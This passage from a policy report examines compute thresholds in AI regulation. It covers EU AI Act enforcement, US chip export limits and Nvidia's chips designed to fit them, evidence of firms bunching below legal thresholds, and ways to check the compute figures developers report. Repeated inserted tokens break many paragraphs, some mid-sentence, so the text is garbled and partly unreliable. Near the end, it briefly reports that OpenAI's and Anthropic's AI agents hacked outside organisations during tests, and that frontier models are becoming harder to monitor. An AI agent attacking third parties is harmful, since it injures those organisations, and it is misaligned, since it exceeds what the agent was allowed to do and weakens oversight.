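No court ruling or Commission decision on the exemption seems to have been published by December 2026. The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, came closest to addressing it. Mondaq reports that the companies the Office asked about training data had neither published summaries of that data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Open-source providers must publish these summaries too, so an open-source licence would not excuse a failure to do so.

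Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives it as 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests directly. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing the replies in October, including some from Chinese companies. It had not named the recipients, and the requests were not a finding that any of them had broken the law.

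The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Customers could also expose a mistaken claim to the exemption. Businesses that build on a model have a right to complain to the Office, and Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a reporting channel for them. A company that built a product on a supposedly open model and could not get the documentation it needed would have a reason to complain.

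European courts have enforced open-source licences in software disputes. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists a February 2024 judgment in which the Paris Court of Appeal awarded damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GNU General Public License. That court had to decide whether Orange had followed the licence's conditions, whereas a court applying the AI Act would have to decide whether a licence's conditions were open enough for the exemption.

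## Chip export controls defined by performance

American export controls on AI chips provide more evidence of how companies respond to technical limits than the EU's compute thresholds and licence tests, which regulators have barely begun to enforce. Since October 2022, the US government has set performance limits, Nvidia has designed chips that stay under them, and the government has changed the limits in response.

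The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. China deliberately links its civilian and military research, which makes it hard to tell which buyers plan such uses. The bureau therefore uses a chip's performance as a proxy for its likely use and requires a licence for sales to any buyer in China.

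### The 2022 limits and the chips made to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Communication speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips idle.

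A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long. Multiplying by the length cancels this out, so 600 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. The bureau later named this score total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100, then one of the main chips for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

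312 × 16 = 4,992

It also exchanges data at 600 GB/s, so it reached both limits. Exporters needed a licence to sell it to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse one. In January 2023, the bureau extended the controls to Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

TPP is easier to establish than training compute because it describes a product that anyone can test. The rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. It also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia could not avoid the rule by selling the A100 with a removable software limit.

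Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800 the following March. They matched the processing performance of the A100 and the newer H100, respectively, but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. The table uses rounded figures from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Communication (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
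| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Covered | Covered |

This was avoidance rather than evasion, since Nvidia sold the chips openly and the rule did not apply to them. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four large Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

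Engineers could reduce the handicap of the slower connections. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which took a third of the compute in the EU's threshold. Its engineers wrote software that sent less data between groups of chips and sent it while the chips were calculating.

### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023, just over 13 months after the first rule. The new rule removed the communication limit (The National Law Review, 2023). Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800.

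The bureau also wanted to cover some chips with a TPP below 4,800 because they were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. It added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Only the parts of the chip made with modern, three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

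For chips made for data centres, the two measures work together like this:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | None | Lighter | Lighter | Strict |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | None | None | Lighter | Strict |
| Below 1,600 | None | None | None | None |

In the lighter category, an exporter could avoid the need for a licence by notifying the bureau, unless the government objected.

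If a manufacturer divided a chip like the A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but the strict controls would still apply because its density would be about 6.0. If the manufacturer divided it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and no control would apply, whatever its density. The drawback is that the buyer would need four times as many chips and more connections between them.

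The 2023 rule also corrected the wording of the 2022 rule. Chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and store the result in 32 bits. The 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest input or output, so a literal reading would have doubled such a chip's score. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 814 square millimetres:

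TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit. Its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, was below 3.2, the level that would have put it in the lighter control category even with a TPP under 2,400. Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's and disabled most of its processing capacity. A smaller chip with the same performance would have been cheaper to make, but below 740 square millimetres its density would have reached 3.2, so Nvidia had to use more silicon than the performance required.

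The H20 was far weaker than the H800 for training. It took nearly seven H20s to match the peak processing speed of one H800. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, and the H20 had higher bandwidth than the H100.

Memory bandwidth is particularly important when a trained model writes text, because the chip reads the model's parameters from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of it about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. If memory is the only bottleneck, the H20 answers a single user faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance. The H100 does better when serving many users at once, because each parameter read from memory can be used for all of them, which makes processing performance matter more.

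The bureau wrote the rule mainly with training in mind. Reasoning models made the omission more serious because they generate large amounts of text, both in their long answers and during reinforcement learning.

In April 2025, about 17 months after the 2023 rule took effect, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its communication speed or a combination of the two. This restored the kind of limit the bureau had dropped in 2023, but through a letter to one company instead of a published rule. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the letter arrived.

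In July, the government said it would grant licences after all. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. On 8 December, according to JD Supra (2026), President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for 25 percent. In eight months, the government had gone from blocking the H20 to promising access to a chip with more than six times its TPP. The 4,800 limit had not changed, so the H200 still needed a licence, but the government was now willing to grant one.

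### Limits drawn around existing chips

On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau now reviews applications for these chips case by case, but still presumes refusal for chips that reach either limit.

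The bureau named the H200 and MI325X as examples, and it seems to have set the limits to fit these chips, which were already on sale. According to AMD's specifications, the MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had fitted its chips to the limits.

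The new rule is also harder to design around. An exporter must show that the total TPP of a chip shipped to China is no more than half the total shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers, it can ship at most 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, has no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, so the bureau no longer relies on the manufacturer's specifications. Exporters must count all traffic with memory chips as memory bandwidth unless they have already counted it as communication, so they cannot leave it out of both totals. Exports must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.

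The case-by-case policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, but Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips must first pass through the United States, so the independent laboratory tests them there and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* (2026), this route added to Beijing's fear that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

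### Who buys the chip and who uses it

A performance limit determines which chips are controlled, but the rules also depend on where a chip goes, who owns the buyer, and what the seller says the chip is for.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that raised national security or missile technology concerns or were under an American arms embargo, except close partners. It worried that buyers there might pass chips on to China. The bureau would presume approval for exports to most of these countries, but it would presume refusal if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Such buyers needed a licence even in countries where other buyers did not. This rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from building data centres abroad and training models there.

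The 2023 rule exempted chips below 4,800 TPP, whatever their performance density, if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300. The company made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, that scored about 4,700. Its chip has an area of 609 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 7.7, so the strict controls would have applied if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres.

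Under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, exporters could send China gaming chips with a performance score above 4,800, or data-centre chips in the lighter category. They had to notify the bureau before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The exception did not cover military users. It let the government examine borderline chips without requiring a full licence application. Supporters of compute thresholds want regulators to use thresholds in a similar way, as a first filter.

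A factory that makes another company's chip design may not know the design's TPP, which is itself a proxy for dangerous use. The bureau therefore told factories to use transistor count as a proxy for TPP. They were to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign if the order came from a restricted country or from a company based in China. The factory could resolve the warning by finding out more about the design.

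**Subsidiaries.** The bureau also keeps an Entity List of named companies that often need a licence even for ordinary American products. It used to treat a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different company. For example, it listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but took two years to add six of its subsidiaries. In September 2025, the bureau extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. Under this rule, two listed owners with 30 percent each would bring a company under the restrictions, but a single listed owner with 49 percent would not. The government suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China.

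Exporters complained that the 2022 rule was too complicated. One told the bureau that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales. The bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculation. Exporters had also found it too burdensome to apply a clause covering any other product that met the performance limits, so the bureau replaced that clause with a list of nine product categories.

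### Remote access

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time on them in a foreign data centre and using them over the internet. The 2023 headquarters test did not cover this if the data centre belonged to a Malaysian company, for example, because the buyer and owner of the chips was Malaysian. A report that Moonshot's major releases might take twice as long without overseas computing suggests that Chinese developers have come to depend on such arrangements.

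The January 2026 policy addresses remote access only for the chips it allows into China or Macau. Applicants must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security about intended remote users based in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or owned by companies based there. A cloud company that receives the chips must screen its customers and keep out military users. Unless the bureau agrees, it may not share the parameters of a model trained on these chips with anyone not disclosed in the licence application.

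On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration acted to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the measure as limiting chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely, while The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes it as barring the chips from such data centres.

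The Vanguard USA article also reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the measure could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Both could be right if Jefferies counted only the sales at risk and not the sales that would replace them. In that case, the estimate would suggest that foreign data centres serving Chinese customers had become a much bigger market than China itself, where Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the latest quarter.

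### The 10^26 control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued what became known as the diffusion rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with limits for many countries expressed in total TPP. It also created the first American export control on AI models. Exporters would have needed a licence to send many countries the weights, or parameters, of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

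The rule did not cover models whose parameters were already public. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download a better model for free. The control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. A developer could also remove its model from the control by publishing the parameters, which would make them available to everyone the rule was meant to keep them from.

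When the bureau issued the rule, a month before Grok-3 came out, no publicly known model had passed 10^26. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, so nobody knows whether developers would have kept models below 10^26 or argued about how to count compute.

The licence condition on H200s now restricts some transfers of model weights based on which chips the developer used, rather than on a compute threshold. It applies equally to small and large models.

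### Smuggling

Smuggling is a form of evasion that would remain a problem however well the bureau defined the chips. On the day President Trump announced the H200 policy, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

Prosecuted cases give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a US research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working. But the central estimate is larger than the reported order for 100,000 A800s, so smuggling may have supplied China with as many chips as legal sales of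 some models did.

### What the controls achieved

The bureau can act much faster than the legislators who set compute thresholds. Export control law lets it issue binding rules without consulting the public first, and it did so in 2022 because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Yet it took about a year to cover the A800 and H800, and the government took about 17 months to restrict the H20. Chinese companies could lawfully stockpile these modified Nvidia chips in the meantime. The bureau seems to have known about the A800 before it acted in 2023, since Nvidia had announced the chip publicly, but it spent much of the year consulting industry experts on the new limits.

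The limits still weakened the chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell. The A800 had a third less communication speed than the A100, and the H20 had about 85 percent less processing performance than the H100. The H20's lower performance supports Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer that stays below a technical threshold gets a weaker product, at least for training. For running models, the H20 shows how a company can recover some of the lost value by using a property that the threshold doesn't measure.

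Evidence suggests that this loss slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported at the end of 2025 that Huawei's chips still trailed Nvidia's in absolute performance.

Despite the controls, DeepSeek-V3 came close to the leading American models, and a US government centre judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber operations when it came out. The controls also encouraged China to develop its own chips. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), but Tom's Hardware reports that it has since lost its entire share. Huawei has meanwhile made significant progress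 in training and running models on its Ascend 910C.

Policymakers in Washington disagree about allowing controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" in a statement by the bureau (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that some officials hoped the sales would slow China's move to its own chips. Democrats in Congress called the policy a huge mistake that would help the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

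Beijing has since prevented a clear test of either view. By May 2026, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, partly because Beijing had advised companies to hold back. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large companies later received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

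The size of the trade is uncertain. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion in quarterly sales covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 96,000 chips, whereas the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of those 600,000 as sales in that quarter, or the reported number may be too high.

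If the number is roughly right, Chinese policy was holding up hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong that American rules would have kept out of China in 2023. A shortage of computing power in China in late 2026 is therefore no longer good evidence that the American controls work.

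## Whether developers stay below thresholds and whether regulators would notice

Nvidia's redesigned chips show that a company will fit a product to a technical limit when enough sales depend on it. It is harder to find out whether AI developers do the same with training compute, because they usually don't publish specifications for their models as chipmakers do for chips. The best measurements of how companies respond to legal thresholds come from other industries, where economists can compare thousands of firms or products above and below a threshold.

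### Bunching in other industries

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and report their employment contracts to the government every month. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for firms that stayed small to avoid these duties. They used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and focused on about 200,000 manufacturers.

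The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, unusually many firms have just under 50 employees and unusually few have just over 50, a pattern economists call bunching. Firms also tend to stay just below 50. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

Garicano and his co-authors estimate from the size of this distortion that the duties cost a firm the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their model, a firm that decides to cross the threshold grows straight to about 59 employees, because the extra profit from growing less would not cover the cost of the duties. If AI developers made the same trade-off, which is only a guess, those planning to train a model with between 10^25 and about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would stay just under 10^25 instead. A company planning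 a run of 10^26 would have to give up 90 percent of its compute to do so. Second-tier developers are therefore the most likely to avoid the rules by training less, because their plans already put them near the threshold.

The French bunching is clearest in the headcounts that firms report in their tax accounts. It is weaker in payroll data, especially when the researchers count full-time equivalents. They think this is because the payroll files estimate working hours poorly and leave out many short jobs. Both sources give similar results for the cost of the duties. But some firms may also have cut their reported headcount by more than their actual headcount, and a regulator that relied on the tax accounts would not see the difference.

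Firms do not always respond this strongly. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, Portugal and India that found slower growth just below similar thresholds but little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes, possibly because enforcement varies or the data are poor.

Japan's fuel-economy rules are closer to a compute threshold, because they depend on a technical property of a product. The target drops in steps as a car's weight increases, so a carmaker can sometimes get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found many cars bunched at the weights where the target drops. They estimate that carmakers responded to the policy by adding an average of 110 kilograms to 10 percent of Japanese vehicles. The added weight made these cars less efficient, although the rule was meant to save fuel. It also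 made them more dangerous to other people in an accident, which by a rough estimate costs Japan about $1 billion a year.

Adding weight to a car is fairly cheap, whereas a developer that cuts training compute usually gets a weaker model. The Japanese result is therefore a better guide to cases where a company can change the measured property without spoiling the product. Companies may also avoid a rule by moving. A study of the US Clean Air Act that Ito and Sallee cite found that firms moved to less regulated counties, but found no evidence that they shrank to qualify for the small-firm exemption. An AI developer could similarly leave the EU market instead of training a smaller model.

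American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and a customer with $15,000 might try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 one day and $6,000 the next. Splitting deposits for this purpose has been a crime since 1986, even if the money is legal and the bank records both deposits correctly. Prosecutors have to show that the customer meant to avoid the report. The tax authorities also used the ban to seize money from small businesses whose cash came from lawful sales, though it was hardly aimed at them, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. The AI Act has no similar offence for keeping a model's training compute below 10^25 FLOP.

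### The lack of evidence about AI models

No published study seems to show AI developers bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. This is weak evidence that they don't, because bunching would be hard to detect in the available data. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models, far too few for the methods used to detect bunching among French firms.

The estimates are also too rough to show bunching below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues put the typical error in their headcounts at about 12 percent. When they drew the expected pattern with an error of about 65 percent, the bunching became almost impossible to see. Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so if several companies had stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimates would scatter them across both sides of the threshold.

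Developers had also trained most of the models on Epoch's list before they had much reason to avoid either threshold, because the EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Later models would make a better test, but their developers have disclosed less.

A model may fall just below a compute threshold for ordinary reasons. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is one of the few known models close enough to the EU's threshold that a regulator might be suspicious. But Alibaba released it almost a year before the EU's duties began, and trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens as smaller models in the series. The number of tokens and the model's size explain the total compute without assuming that Alibaba had the AI Act in mind.

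There is some evidence that large developers are willing to accept the duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to systemic-risk models, and Meta did not sign. But the signatories were mostly companies with models far above the threshold, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a developer would do if it could stay below the threshold by trimming one training run.

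### GPT-5 as a test case

OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and probably fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California later adopted, so at first it looks like a more likely case of avoidance. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5.

Epoch thinks OpenAI chose the smaller training run for commercial reasons, because reasoning training was better value and competitors left little time to build a bigger model. Epoch inferred this from outside the company, but the dates support it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no American law with a 10^26 threshold was in force, and Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. The model also used more than six times the compute of the EU's threshold, so it stayed in the upper tier there despite the smaller run.

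The estimate for GPT-5 is another reason to doubt that OpenAI was avoiding the threshold, because a company that wanted the best model it could train without crossing 10^26 would have had little reason to stop a third below it. But the estimate is not very reliable. It is slightly higher than the 6.4 × 10^25 that Epoch's earlier list gives for GPT-4.5, and Epoch says GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

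A ban modelled on the one for bank deposits would be hard to apply to a case like this. OpenAI could cite costs, competition and lack of time, and a prosecutor would need internal records to show that a legal threshold had also influenced its decision. Mixed motives are likely to be common, since most ways of reducing training compute also save money.

A developer's motive for staying below a threshold does not affect whether the law covers its model. A capable model that falls below the threshold because its developer was efficient leaves the same gap as one deliberately kept below it, and in both cases the remedy is to change the threshold or designate the model. Motive matters more when a developer has given a false figure, but the regulator first has to notice that the figure is false.

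### Why regulators depend on the developer's figure

No public estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed frontier models released in 2026. Researchers could estimate the compute for some earlier models from the number of parameters and training tokens, but developers now rarely publish either. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

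A company cannot sell a model and keep it secret, so it is more likely to evade a threshold by reporting a false compute total. A regulator could test the model and check whether its abilities fit the reported compute. But DeepSeek-V3 performed nearly as well as models that probably used about ten times more compute, so an honest report can look suspicious. If a provider reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and its test scores implied an estimate of 2 × 10^25, the difference would be no larger than the average error in Epoch's method. Such tests can help a regulator decide which models to investigate first, but they cannot show that a provider lied.

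The table lists other checks that governments use or researchers have proposed.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the developer reached its total | The developer writes it |
| Audit of training records | Whether the logs support the total | The auditor needs access to the logs |
| Reports from cloud companies | How many chips a customer rented and for how long | Misses data centres that developers own |
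| Electricity monitoring | Large, steady use of power | Cannot separate training from other heavy computing |
| Chip or cluster registration | Who has enough hardware for a large run | Does not show what the owner did with it |
| Metering on the chip | The number of operations performed | Nobody has a working prototype |
| Forensic accounting | Spending that does not fit the reported total | One run may be a tiny part of a large company's spending |
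| Whistleblowers | False totals and undisclosed training | Someone has to come forward |

The AI Office can demand a provider's technical documentation, but a provider that reports a false compute total can write documents to match. Training logs are harder to fake convincingly because they record the progress of a training run over weeks, and an auditor could compare them with chip and power records. The Office's right to inspect these logs on site is doubtful. Mondaq's account of the Office's powers describes inspections of premises and staff interviews only for certain AI systems. For model providers, it lists information requests and model evaluations. An evaluation shows what a model can do but does not establish how much compute was used to train it.

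**Cloud companies.** A cloud company's billing records already contain much of what a regulator would need. At its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, an Nvidia H100 performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour:

10^25 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

A developer that rented fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours, trained in 16-bit format and used no other chips could not have reached the EU's threshold. Renting more doesn't prove that a developer reached it, since the developer may have used the chips inefficiently or for experiments that don't count toward the threshold. Regulators can therefore use rental records to rule out some developers and decide which others to question.

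Ansari rates this check as deployable now. President Biden's executive order required cloud companies to report on large clusters and verify the identity of foreign customers, which showed that such a system could be administered. President Trump revoked the order before anyone had tested the system's accuracy against dishonest customers. The AI Act does not require cloud companies to report large training runs.

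Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a system that did so with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Such a system would still produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs and the system were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such systems against customers who try to disguise their work.

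Power companies already meter large data centres, and a big training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But a weather simulation can draw power in much the same way, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often power monitoring would wrongly flag such work as AI training.

A register of advanced chips would show the regulator who owns large numbers of them, though smuggled chips would be missing. Metering would have each chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that engineers use for debugging, but they are not secure against a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they started at the end of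 2026, regulators could start relying on it sometime between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

Forensic accountants could compare a company's reported compute with what it spent on chips, cloud services and power. This would work better for small companies than for large ones. Jack Clark estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7–10 million. That would be most of a small laboratory's budget and hard to explain away, but only about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

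Whistleblowers inside a company can report what outside measurements miss, such as an instruction to leave part of a training run out of the compute total. The EU has introduced confidential tools for whistleblowers and complaints, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate lies, which usually require several people to keep quiet. An engineer is less likely to report a questionable reading of the counting rules, because it may not look like wrongdoing and may even be correct.

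None of these checks gives a precise total, but together they would make a large lie risky. They would do little about small discrepancies, especially since the Commission's guidelines allow a provider's estimate to be off by 30 percent.

### Training spread over many sites

Many proposals for monitoring compute assume that frontier training needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a computer model that developers could spread very large training runs across hardware at many small sites, though less efficiently than in one place. The result relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments, and there is no public evidence that any developer has used this approach to escape a compute threshold.

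Rahman recommends that regulators look for such training through whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting, none of which requires finding one large building. He also wants owners to register computing clusters above set limits on processing power or memory. A memory limit makes sense because large models need a lot of memory as well as fast chips.

Lower limits would put more universities and ordinary businesses on the register. That burden may be reasonable under the strict international ban on large training runs that his institute proposes, where one hidden run could defeat the agreement. It is harder to justify under the AI Act or SB 53, which let developers train models of any size and mostly require them to test, document and report. To evade those laws, a company would have to accept slower training and risk exposure, only to escape duties that its larger competitors already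 perform.

### The EU's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents from model providers, evaluate their models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. In serious cases, it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

The Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data in August, roughly one company for each member of the compliance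 team.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible when staff are scarce, but most of those providers are far above 10^25 FLOP, so their status is not in doubt. The Office would then have less time to check developers just below the threshold, where a false or mistaken count would matter most.

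The first investigations fit this pattern. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin was summarising the report and had not verified it independently. A wire story on the Swiss site cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, also names both companies.

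Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the published descriptions of these requests mentions a check on training compute.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If the exemption applies, the Office would also have trouble demanding compute records for a model that a company uses only in its own research.

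In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups urge EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers say about compute use and test results. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. By early December, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine, a formal evaluation or a restriction on any model under its new powers, so developers could not yet judge how strictly it would use them.

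### What a violation could cost

The EU can fine a large model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and the same maximum applies if the provider ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer. This helps enforce a compute threshold because the Commission can fine a provider for giving a false figure even if the two still disagree about whether the model exceeded the threshold. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

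For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. California could count several violations, for instance if a developer published neither its safety framework nor its transparency report, but it would need to impose 300 maximum penalties to match the EU's.

A company that considered only money would compare what it saved by lying with the likely fine, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

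| Chance of a maximum fine | Expected EU fine | Expected SB 53 fine, one violation |
|---|---|---|
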